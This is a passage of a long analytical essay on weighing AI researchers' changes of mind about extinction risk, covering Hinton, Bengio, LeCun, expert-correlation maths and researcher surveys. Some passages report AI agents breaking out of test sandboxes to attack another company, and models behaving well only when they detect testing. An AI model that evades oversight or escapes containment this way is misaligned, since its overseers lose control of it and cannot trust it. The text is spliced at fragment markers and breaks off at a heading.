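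Bengio had more to lose than Hinton. He was 59, still ran a large research institute in Montreal, and had spent years arguing in print that current methods lacked something essential. His essay describes the threat to his identity as a useful scientist. He also had to redirect his research, which Hinton, who had retired, did not. By the economists' reasoning, Bengio's public reversal deserves somewhat more weight than Hinton's because it was harder to make.

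Since then, Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. In 2025 he also founded LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI, with about $30 million from donors. He couldn't have been sure of any of this when he changed his mind in the spring of 2023, so it casts little doubt on his reasons. But it would now be awkward for him to change back, which makes his continuing alarm weaker evidence than his first alarm was, though this doesn't imply that he is dishonest.

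### Mark Lynas and genetically modified crops

DiPaolo thought that only experiments could show how audiences treat converts, because listeners might see a convert as unusually well informed or as fickle. One such experiment concerns Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who helped start the campaign against genetically modified crops in the 1990s and destroyed trial plots himself. In January 2013 he told a farming conference in Oxford that he had been wrong, and apologised.

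In *Conversion messages and attitude change*, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned American adults to watch one of three clips from a talk by Lynas. In one clip he explained the benefits of the crops and left out his past. In another he described his old beliefs and said he had changed his mind. In the third he also explained why, including his realisation that the movement he had helped to lead was against science. The researchers then measured the participants' attitudes to the crops.

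In the study subtitled *Strong arguments, not costly signals*, both clips about Lynas's conversion improved attitudes more than the plain argument did, and the longer explanation of his reasons worked no better than the shorter account. The researchers had expected the conversion story to work by making Lynas seem more credible, as the theory of costly signals implies, but they found little sign of this. Viewers who saw him describe his change of mind rated his arguments as stronger, and those ratings accounted for the difference in attitudes.

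Lyons thought the reason might be that a conversion story is naturally two-sided, because the speaker sets out the old belief and then answers it. Someone who had always supported the crops could do that too. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, since the clips differed in more than whether Lynas mentioned his past, and the researchers randomized which clip viewers saw but not what they thought of his arguments. It also used only one speaker, on a subject where most scientists already agreed with his new view.

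Still, the result gives readers of Hinton and Bengio a reason to check their reactions. An argument is no stronger because the person making it used to reject its conclusion. Someone who finds Hinton's case about control persuasive can test that reaction by imagining the same case made by a person who has believed it since the 1990s. There are several such people, though few newspapers wrote about them before 2023.

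## Whether the changes of mind are independent of one another

When three celebrated researchers become alarmed within six months, how strongly they confirm one another depends on how likely they were to make the same mistake. If they were likely to go wrong together, counting all three would be like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true, an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

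In the earlier example of the alarmed expert, one change of mind raised an outsider's credence from 10% to 16%. If three such experts changed their minds independently, the outsider could apply the same likelihood ratio three times, raising the credence to about a third. If whatever moved one expert was bound to move the other two, the second and third changes of mind would add no evidence, and the credence should stay at 16%.

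### How much three correlated experts are worth

A formula from statistics covers the cases in between. Take n equally reliable experts who each estimate the same quantity, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one expert's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err by the same amount in the same direction. The average of their estimates is as accurate as an average from this many independent experts:

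effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent errors partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. Averaging n estimates therefore cuts the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, to 1/n of a single expert's. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance falls only to (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of a single expert's, where ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The reciprocal of that fraction is the number of independent experts whose average would have the same variance. Three experts with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15 independent experts.

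| Correlation between errors | Three experts count as | 300 experts count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The effective number of independent judgements cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If the hundreds of people who signed the extinction statement of May 2023 had errors correlated at 0.8, their signatures together counted as at most 1.25 independent judgements.

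Nobody has measured the correlation for Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter, and 0.8 is only an illustration. It probably isn't small, because for most of their careers all three thought human-level AI was many decades away, and all three now think they overestimated the time. People who shared that error could easily share another. Hofstadter's errors are probably less correlated with the other two's, since he came from cognitive science and had a low opinion of neural networks.

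### The same programs in the same months

The plainest link between the three is that a few similar programs surprised them all at about the same time. Hinton told Neil deGrasse Tyson, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, that he got really nervous at the beginning of 2023. According to the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he was worried by the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT and PaLM. By 3 May, as Fortune (2023) reported, he had also revised his opinion of how well such systems could reason, and Bengio was reaching the same view of GPT-4 that spring. All these programs were large language models trained on enormous amounts of human writing. If fluent text makes a program look cleverer than it is, it could have fooled all three men at once.

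Experts' agreement can be informative even when they all rely on the same evidence. Three geologists who examine the same rock core separately are more trustworthy than one, because they are unlikely to misread it in the same way, though their agreement can't rule out that somebody mislabelled the core. If the rock is so clear that any competent geologist would reach the same conclusion, one geologist is nearly as good as three. An outsider who counts the three as one then loses little, because that one opinion is already strong evidence.

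It matters whether the three researchers judged the programs independently, and there are good signs that they did, because each tested them against a different expectation. Hinton was comparing learning rules, and Bengio was looking for the deliberate reasoning that he had argued was missing. Hofstadter was asking whether the words meant anything, as he explained to Kim in the June 2023 podcast interview *Doug Hofstadter*. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that strung together randomly chosen words along grammatical paths. Some of its sentences sounded fairly meaningful, but he decided they meant nothing because the words did not correspond to anything in the world. By 2023 he thought the new systems' words did correspond to things in the world, consistently enough that he had to credit the systems with meaning, and so with ideas and some thinking.

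Hofstadter's old program had taught him how easily random text can pass for sense, so he was better prepared than most people for the error the three might share. He had also noticed ChatGPT's failures, and described its proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false when n is 1. The programs have improved for three more years since then, so it is unlikely that fluency alone fooled all three about what the programs could do. The three could still share an error about how soon such programs would overtake people, or about what would happen then.

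### Who had heard whom

Changes of mind can also be linked by influence, when one researcher treats another's opinion as part of the evidence. In his August 2023 essay, Bengio credits Hinton's late-May lecture at Cambridge for the argument about shared learning, but not for his own shorter timeline. The dates support his account, since in March he signed the letter calling for a pause, five or six weeks before Hinton's departure from Google became public.

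Hinton probably wasn't following Bengio either, because he had written to Roger Grosse about the danger in February. But he and Bengio have known each other for decades and may have talked that winter, so the public dates can't establish whether Hinton changed his mind independently.

Hinton and Bengio seem to have made separate judgements about timelines from much the same evidence. Their views overlap more on what machines would do after matching people. Any flaw in Hinton's argument about shared learning would also be a flaw in Bengio's view. They also had a similar worry about machines that set their own aims, and both were describing the same weeks of tinkering with the same models. Hinton's big worry, in the remarks that MIT Sloan reported, was that somebody would sooner or later "wire into them the ability to create their own subgoals", and he noted that some versions of the technology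 could already do it. Bengio's example was AutoGPT, a program from the spring of 2023 that turned a chatbot into an agent pursuing a goal on the internet.

Hofstadter brought up Hinton unprompted near the end of the interview with Kim. He had seen Hinton on video and recalled him saying that part of him regretted his life's work and that the new systems might matter as much as the wheel. Hofstadter didn't say that this had changed his mind. Earlier, he had traced his doubts through chess, Go, machine translation and poetry, and his fear was at least nine years old. He picked up mostly a mood from Hinton, who told other interviewers that spring that he had no real regrets. Hearing a central figure in the field sound worried may have made it easier for Hofstadter to speak, but there is little sign that it gave him the belief.

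### Information cascades

Influence can also spread through a whole profession in what economists call an information cascade. People in a cascade change their minds, each for a sensible reason, whereas people in the chain reaction that Kuran described reveal opinions they already held.

Suppose researchers with no prior opinion take turns announcing whether they think AI is dangerous. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers concluded, but not their evidence. If the reasons on each side balance exactly, a researcher goes with their own evidence.

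1. The first researcher follows their own evidence and announces alarm.
2. The second researcher's evidence is alarming too, so they agree.
3. The third researcher's evidence is reassuring, but it is one piece against two, so the third announces alarm as well.
4. The fourth learns nothing from the third, who would have announced alarm in any case, and is therefore in the same position. So is everybody after that.

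If AI is in fact safe, the first two researchers both have evidence that points the wrong way with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and both have evidence that points the right way 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, their announcements cancel, and the next pair starts afresh. A false alarm therefore spreads through the profession in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. If a hundred researchers with evidence of the same quality voted without hearing one another, the majority would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times. The cascade does worse because nearly all of the evidence stays private.

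Bengio changed his mind before Hinton publicly resigned in 2023, so he was not reacting to the resignation, though Hinton may have influenced him privately. Hofstadter was not simply deferring to the two of them, because he had been frightened long before. It is harder to rule out Hinton's influence on the hundreds who signed the statement at the end of May, because by then every researcher deciding whether to sign knew he had resigned.

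But much of the worry in the field predates all of this. In the 2022 survey with the 5% median, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. These respondents could not have been reacting to ChatGPT or to Hinton's warning. They had less expertise than Hinton on any single point, but their answers are more independent of the events of 2023.

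The warnings of September 2026 fit the pattern better. The day after Coxon resigned and Hubinger gave his figure of over 10%, Axios noted that influential figures such as Hinton had held similar views for years. The next day, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Someone who read both could count Hinton twice, first as support for Hubinger and then as the source of a separate 10% estimate. But Hinton was commenting on someone else's number, and within days he gave only a very wide range as his own estimate.

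Semafor also named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom it described as a long-standing believer that AI would advance gradually and be made safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But *If Anyone Builds It* records that in 2023 he had already given a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He had mostly changed his mind about how soon this could happen. Coxon's resignation gave several people who were already worried an occasion to say so in the same week.

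### Hinton's own estimate and his pooled one

An expert's estimate can also include other people's opinions. A person's own estimate is the probability they reach alone, and their pooled estimate is the one they state after allowing for what others think. Hinton gives both in a recording of a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. About 38 minutes in, he says that he actually thinks the existential risk is more than 50%, "but I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He then says that a plausible figure that takes into account "the opinions of everybody I know" is "sort of 10 to ...". Printed versions of the first remark differ by a word or two but give the same figure.

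Hinton's public numbers are easy to misread without that passage. *If Anyone Builds It* gives only his "more than 50 percent" figure, and ZME Science's report on his BBC Radio 4 interview gives only the 10% to 20%. Neither misquotes him, but the first makes him seem more than twice as worried as the second does.

Hinton's pooled estimate is more useful to someone who will hear from nobody else, because other experts know things he doesn't. Someone who is collecting several opinions should ask for his own estimate, because the pooled one already includes the other experts' views.

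Suppose Hinton's own estimate is 50% and a sceptic's is 0%, so their average is 25%. Suppose also that Hinton's pooled estimate is 15%, because he gives the sceptic's view 70% of the weight and his own 30%. If the collector averages that pooled estimate with the sceptic's 0%, the result is 7.5%. The sceptic's view then has 85% of the weight and Hinton's has 15%, though the collector meant to weight them equally.

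The same mistake can happen in the other direction. If the sceptic has heard Hinton and moved from 0% to 15% out of respect for him, averaging that 15% with Hinton's 50% gives 32.5%, and this time Hinton counts twice. Pooled estimates can also change when nothing has happened in AI. If Hinton decided to give his own view the same weight as the sceptic's, his pooled figure would rise from 15% to 25%, and a newspaper might report that he had become more alarmed.

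Pooling opinions also depends on knowing what others think. Earlier in the recording, Hinton had apparently put Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster at 99.999%, a figure that *If Anyone Builds It* rejects as an insane degree of confidence. Hinton did not explain how much weight he gave each person's view.

It is harder to tell whether Bengio's figure is his own estimate or already takes other people's views into account. In July 2023 he put the probability of catastrophe at about 20%, which looks close to Hinton's 10% to 20%. He built the figure from parts, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. That sounds like his own estimate, in which case he was a good deal less worried than Hinton. But his essay recommends aggregating all views that are consistent with facts and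 logic, including those one disagrees with, so he may have already allowed for the doubters. Averaging the researchers' figures would make little sense even if none of them took other people's views into account, because Hubinger's covers extinction within ten years, while Christiano's counts from when somebody builds powerful AI.

Pooling makes a cascade possible. The third researcher in the example pooled correctly, which is why the fourth learned nothing from the announcement. If the third had said "my own evidence is reassuring, but I am deferring to my colleagues", the fourth would have learned something, and the cascade could have stopped there. Hinton did roughly this in 2024 when he gave both his own estimate and the one he had adjusted for other people's views.

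### What a record of independence would look like

The best evidence that an expert reached a view alone is a dated note, written before the others had spoken, that gives the view and the reasons for it. Hinton's email to Grosse in February 2023 comes close, because it gives a horizon of 20 years and predates everyone else's public alarm. Bengio's fullest account dates from August, after the lecture he credits, so an outsider has to rely partly on his memory to separate what he thought in March from what he learned in May. Mitchell's notes record what Hofstadter feared in 2014, but not how he thought about timelines in the winter of 2022–23.

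A group that wanted to measure how independent experts' judgments are would ask them all the same question at the same time, before any of them saw the others' answers. It would record each expert's estimate and reasons before asking for a pooled estimate. If it also asked for forecasts of events within the next year or two, it could later compare the experts' errors and calculate how correlated they are, which outsiders now have to guess.

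Until somebody does that, it makes sense to look for experts who came to the question in a different way. By the formula, a fourth researcher who was impressed by GPT-4 and whose errors had the same correlation of 0.8 would raise the effective number only from 1.15 to 1.18. An equally reliable expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to about 2.15. The errors might be unrelated because the expert had studied how companies and governments handle dangerous technology and had never been much impressed by a chatbot.

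## Researchers who did not move, or moved towards less worry

Most people who follow the subject have heard that Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter became frightened of AI. Hardly anyone could name a researcher who reconsidered the risk in 2023 and felt much as before, because newspapers seldom report that. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when people are far more likely to notice some cases than others.

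Suppose that of 200 eminent researchers, 20 become more worried in a given year, 20 become less worried and 160 don't change. If journalists write about half of those who became more worried and a tenth of those who became less worried, readers hear of ten people moving one way and two moving the other. It then seems that five times as many researchers are becoming more worried as less worried, when the numbers are equal. Readers also don't hear about the 160 who didn't change their minds.

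### Who gets onto the lists

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects eleven prominent people's published estimates of the chance of disaster, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Ten of the eleven put it at 10% or more, compared with only about half of the AI researchers in a large December 2024 survey. Eleven people picked at random from an evenly split field would include ten or more with estimates that high only about 0.6% of the time. The list draws partly on PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, and people often become well known in this debate because their estimates are striking.

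Lists of warnings also mix people who changed their minds with people who never did. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from September 2026, includes Hinton and Bengio, but at least two of the five, Yudkowsky and Jacob Coxon, were not reporting a change of mind.

Audiences are self-selected too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled people attending a discussion at Harvard. Before it began, they put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and to the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

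Reassurance makes the news if it is blunt enough and comes from somebody famous. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday and suggested that the leaders who warned of one had ulterior motives. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so an outsider would expect Huang to say something like this whether or not it was true. Readers almost never hear about the researcher who thought the risk was 3% in 2020 and still thinks so.

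One way to avoid selection bias is to choose a group before finding out how its members reacted. The committee that gave Hinton, Bengio and LeCun the 2018 Turing Award could not have known what each would think of ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed and LeCun did not. This is fairer evidence than a list of warnings, but three people are a tiny sample. If only 30% of comparable researchers had become alarmed, a random group of three would still include at least two alarmed researchers about 22% of the time.

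### LeCun's position

LeCun ran AI research at Meta when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and he understood as well as anyone how they worked. In June 2023 he called worry about an existential threat "preposterous" and predicted that large language models would be a passing fad, according to *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023). He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 1 October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but the phrase referred only to that summer's incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their tests.

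LeCun's argument begins with what he thinks language models lack, which is an understanding of their surroundings and the ability to predict what will happen next. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that these systems manipulate language and so fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He admits that they are useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as saying that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that outside mathematics and software, present AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already gathered (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026).

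LeCun also expects progress to be gradual, so that no machine will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. In Seoul he said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Three years earlier he had argued that asking how to make superhuman AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). Angelo (2026) quotes him as seeing "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

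Yann LeCun thinks warnings about AI risk do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says they are making some high school students depressed. He is more concerned that big technology companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, according to El Destape's *Está delirando*.

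The turbojet comparison helps show where LeCun disagrees with Bengio. Bengio also put off the problem of control, until GPT-4 led him to think he knew roughly what the design would be. LeCun thinks nobody has found the design yet, so for him the old reason for waiting still holds. The two men reason in much the same way but have different opinions of language models.

Plenty of researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results of a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in early October 2026. About 52% thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, would take a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. The survey was small, and 22% of the respondents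 said that such AI already existed, so they can't all have meant the same thing by the term.

LeCun's account of the Hugging Face attack helps his case less. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because OpenAI had done a horrible job of designing its sandboxes, the isolated environments for testing. He may be right about the sandboxes, but nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into another company. Hinton described the same problem, a system carrying out its instructions by means nobody intended, when he imagined an AI that gets rid of people to cut carbon dioxide. LeCun called the accident "totally preventable", but he also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Those labs would have to contain any dangerous system they built, so his remark is a reason to think catastrophe more likely if AI does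 surpass people.

### What his steadiness is worth

Woodard points out that people deserve credit for reconsidering a question, whether or not their answer changes. She repeats a remark attributed, perhaps wrongly, to the philosopher A. J. Ayer: "My second thoughts on existentialism are the same as my first." LeCun has argued about AI risk in public for years, so he has certainly heard the other side, but outsiders can't tell whether he ever seriously considered it.

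Even a sincere refusal to move is weaker evidence than a change of mind. In the earlier example with unrelated causes, an expert had a 64% chance of staying calm if the risk was high and about a 78% chance if it was low, a likelihood ratio of 0.82. An outsider who started at 10% and learned only that LeCun had stayed calm should drop to about 8%. If the outsider had already counted Hinton and Bengio as two independent changes of mind, which is generous, learning that LeCun had stayed calm would lower their credence from 24% to 20%. In this example, it takes two or three calm experts to offset one newly alarmed expert, because most experts would stay calm whether the risk was high or low.

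The figure also depends on LeCun having been open to persuasion. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, people mocked his ideas about neural networks for decades before those ideas succeeded. Someone with that history has good reason to trust his own judgement over the majority's, and may keep doing so when the majority is right. If there was an even chance that he would have kept his view whatever evidence he saw, his lack of worry lowers the outsider's credence only from 10% to 9.3%.

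LeCun has a financial interest in his opinion. AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to pursue an alternative to language models, and it would be expensive for him to concede that they might reach human-level intelligence after all. But the opinion can't have come from that interest, because he already held it at Meta, which was spending heavily on the models he was disparaging. His forecasting record is a better reason for caution. Three years after he predicted that language models would fade, he was complaining that every lab in Silicon Valley was building them.

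A person with a very low estimate can also revise it a great deal without anyone noticing. If LeCun put the risk at 0.01% and then met evidence ten times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't, he should have moved to about 0.1%. He would still have told Forlini that he wasn't worried at all. An estimate that low is hard to defend, because it requires him to be almost certain that he is right on a question where two colleagues with the same training and the same prize think the chance is at least 10%.

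### Bengio moves both ways

Bengio became more hopeful about one part of the problem during 2025. In January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). Three years earlier, he had felt "desperate" because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. He was now "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals.

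The reason was Scientist AI, a design that Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is developing. He explained it in April to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Developers first train today's models to imitate what people write and then to produce answers that people like, and the models pick up aims of their own from both stages. Bengio would train a model to estimate how likely it is that a statement is true. Such a model would have no preference about the answer, just as a weather model has none about whether it rains. Companies could then use it to check other systems. It would estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio has also extended the design to agents, which would use the same honest predictor to choose actions likely to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal.

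He explains why current methods fail by comparing AI training to controlling speeding with detectors on a motorway. Drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there, and today's models similarly behave well when they can tell someone is testing them. He wants models to behave like drivers who believe God is always watching.

Bengio told Wiblin that his confidence came mostly from about eight months of mathematical work, in which he had turned an intuition into precise conditions. If a developer meets those conditions, he says, the AI is vanishingly unlikely to do something bad of its own accord. The guarantee doesn't cover people who deliberately use the AI for harm.

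An outsider might reasonably welcome this as a sign that Bengio still responds to arguments. When he first became concerned, he sought reassurance from people who thought all would be well, but they didn't convince him. His own research later did, though people easily overrate their own research. In April he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also admitted to Goldman that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his confidence, and critics doubt that the method would be so reliable in practice or arrive in time. Until others have checked the proofs, most people can only take his word for it, as they had to with the research that shortened his timeline in 2023.

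His relief was also narrower than the headlines implied. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to impose a worldwide dictatorship was now probably more likely than a loss of control, because he could see a way to prevent a loss of control. The month he announced his optimism, he also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that competition was keeping companies from paying attention to how their systems fail. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting report that he compared a new model to a baby tiger that may or may not grow up friendly.

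By November, Yoshua Bengio expected trouble sooner. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he attributes this to the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, and to the attack on Hugging Face. He didn't state a probability. LawZero had changed its research plans to aim for results that could matter earlier, and Bengio wanted companies to stop developing more capable systems.

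January's hope and November's urgency are compatible, because a safe method prevents a disaster only if it works and developers adopt it early enough.

chance that the method averts disaster = chance that it works × chance that developers adopt it in time

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bengio had once given his approach a 20% chance of working and a 50% chance of being adopted in time, for an overall chance of 10%. If the mathematics raised the chance of it working to 60%, the overall chance would rise to 30%. If the events of 2026 then halved the chance of adoption in time, the overall chance would fall to 15%. He would be more hopeful than when he started but much less hopeful than in January, and a newspaper could report either change as dramatic.

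It is hard to find another researcher of Bengio's standing who announced in 2025 or 2026 that they had become less worried. There may be few of them. But Bengio's relief made headlines largely because he had been famous for his alarm, and a less well-known researcher who quietly became less worried would have given no interviews about it.

### When one-way traffic needs explaining

According to Diogenes Laertius (1925), in *Vitae philosophorum*, Arcesilaus made his joke about eunuchs when somebody asked why the Epicureans gained converts and never lost any. The questioner was implying that people who had examined both sides preferred Epicurus. Woodard calls this one-way pattern of conversion asymmetric epistemic migration and thinks it can be evidence for the view that gains the converts, provided that there isn't an explanation less flattering to that view.

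More people sometimes move one way than the other only because one side started out much bigger. If a field has 950 calm researchers and 50 worried ones, and 10% of each group changes its mind, ninety-five people become worried and five become calm, even though both groups lose the same share of their members. The useful comparison is therefore between the shares that leave each group. If the Epicureans were a small school, a lack of defectors would be less remarkable than the questioner supposed.

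Arcesilaus replied that some changes can't be undone, whatever their merits. Becoming famous for warning about AI may be one of them, and fashions and careers can make a change hard to undo for a whole profession. One of Woodard's examples is the apparent drift of academic Marxists towards the liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls. When philosophers discussed this drift online, one joked that he liked the principle that A is refuted if 50 famous philosophers move from A to B.

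AI systems keep improving, so the surprises researchers notice are mostly new abilities, which tend to shorten their timelines. But reasonable forecasters allow for progress in advance, and by the rule that Carlsmith used, they can't expect to keep being surprised in the same direction. If a profession's timelines keep getting shorter, its members were probably too slow to react at first, and they may still be.

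### What four surveys of researchers found

The best evidence about the whole field comes from the surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The questions hardly change between rounds, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the third round as a rerun of the first two with nearly identical wording. AI Impacts sent out the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports its results.

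| Survey | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of extinction or something comparably bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% |

The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18. Eight of those years are time that passed between the forecasts, and the other 19 are revision. Nearly all of the revision came after ChatGPT, and 12 years of it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when Hinton and Bengio were also shortening their timelines.

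The dates in these forecasts are much less reliable than the changes in them. When AI Impacts asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task, though a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The dates also depend on whom a survey asks. Before the first AI Impacts survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had put the question to a different set of experts and got a 50% date of around 2040 to 2050. Most of the field has only recently reached a date that some specialists gave more than a decade ago.

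A shift of three points in the share of worried researchers was enough to double the median in the risk column, the figure that newspapers quote, in a single year. This is because people answer such questions in round numbers. In 2022, 48% of the researchers gave a very bad outcome a chance of at least 10%, so the median was the next popular answer, 5%. In 2024, 51% did, and the median rose to 10%. The average, which doesn't jump in this way, rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. Even the three-point shift is uncertain, because the 2022 question asked about an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, while the 2024 question added permanent disempowerment.

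The surveys show timelines shortening a great deal and the estimated risk rising a little. The question about risk sets no deadline, so a researcher who now thinks AI will surpass people sooner, but is no less sure that people can control it, has no reason to change their answer. The typical researcher seems to have done what Hinton did, and revised the date far more than the danger. The surveys also contradict the impression that researchers moved only towards more worry. The worried and less worried groups were nearly equal in size in 2022, so if many calm researchers became worried over the next two years, almost as many must have gone the other way or left the sample.

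However, AI Impacts doesn't ask the same people each time, so its results can shift without anybody changing their mind. Thousands of newcomers entered the field after ChatGPT, and those who join because of an impressive product may well expect rapid progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers 2,778 researchers. For the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580. It thinks people at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where it finds researchers to survey.

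Researchers did answer the fourth survey at a quiet time in the debate, in December 2024. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, says the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, until the Hugging Face attack. Half of the researchers who replied to the survey privately gave disaster a chance of 10% or more, at a time when few headlines said so.

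Newer surveys are smaller and use different questions, so their results can't be added to the table. In the Cybernews survey, 30% of the researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

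### Asking the same people again

Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show individuals changing their minds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers ran in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Over three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. They finally judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction, so the result doesn't show whether the experts had changed their minds about the kind of risk the 2023 warnings described.

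The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts. Its first report shows how easily readers can misunderstand survey figures. The institute asked the experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe AI progress as rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the report originally presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that progress will be slow could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

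The same institute had earlier run a tournament in which experts and skilled general forecasters estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%. The median among the general forecasters, whom the institute had chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions about world events, was about 0.4%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

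The institute then arranged closer discussions among 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group were specialists, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics were mostly general forecasters, whose median was 0.12%. The participants read each other's arguments, talked, and worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

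The sceptics had volunteered for weeks of argument, so they were willing to listen. The two groups disagreed much less about the long term. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Most of the sceptics' confidence about this century came from thinking that such changes take a long time.

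## How earlier reversals by eminent scientists turned out

Nobody will know for years whether Hinton and Bengio were right to become alarmed. Some other eminent scientists changed their minds in public long enough ago that we can now judge their new views against later evidence. The cases below concern smoking, global warming, genetic engineering and intelligent machines, though the last is still unresolved.

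### Graham and Muller checked their own doubts

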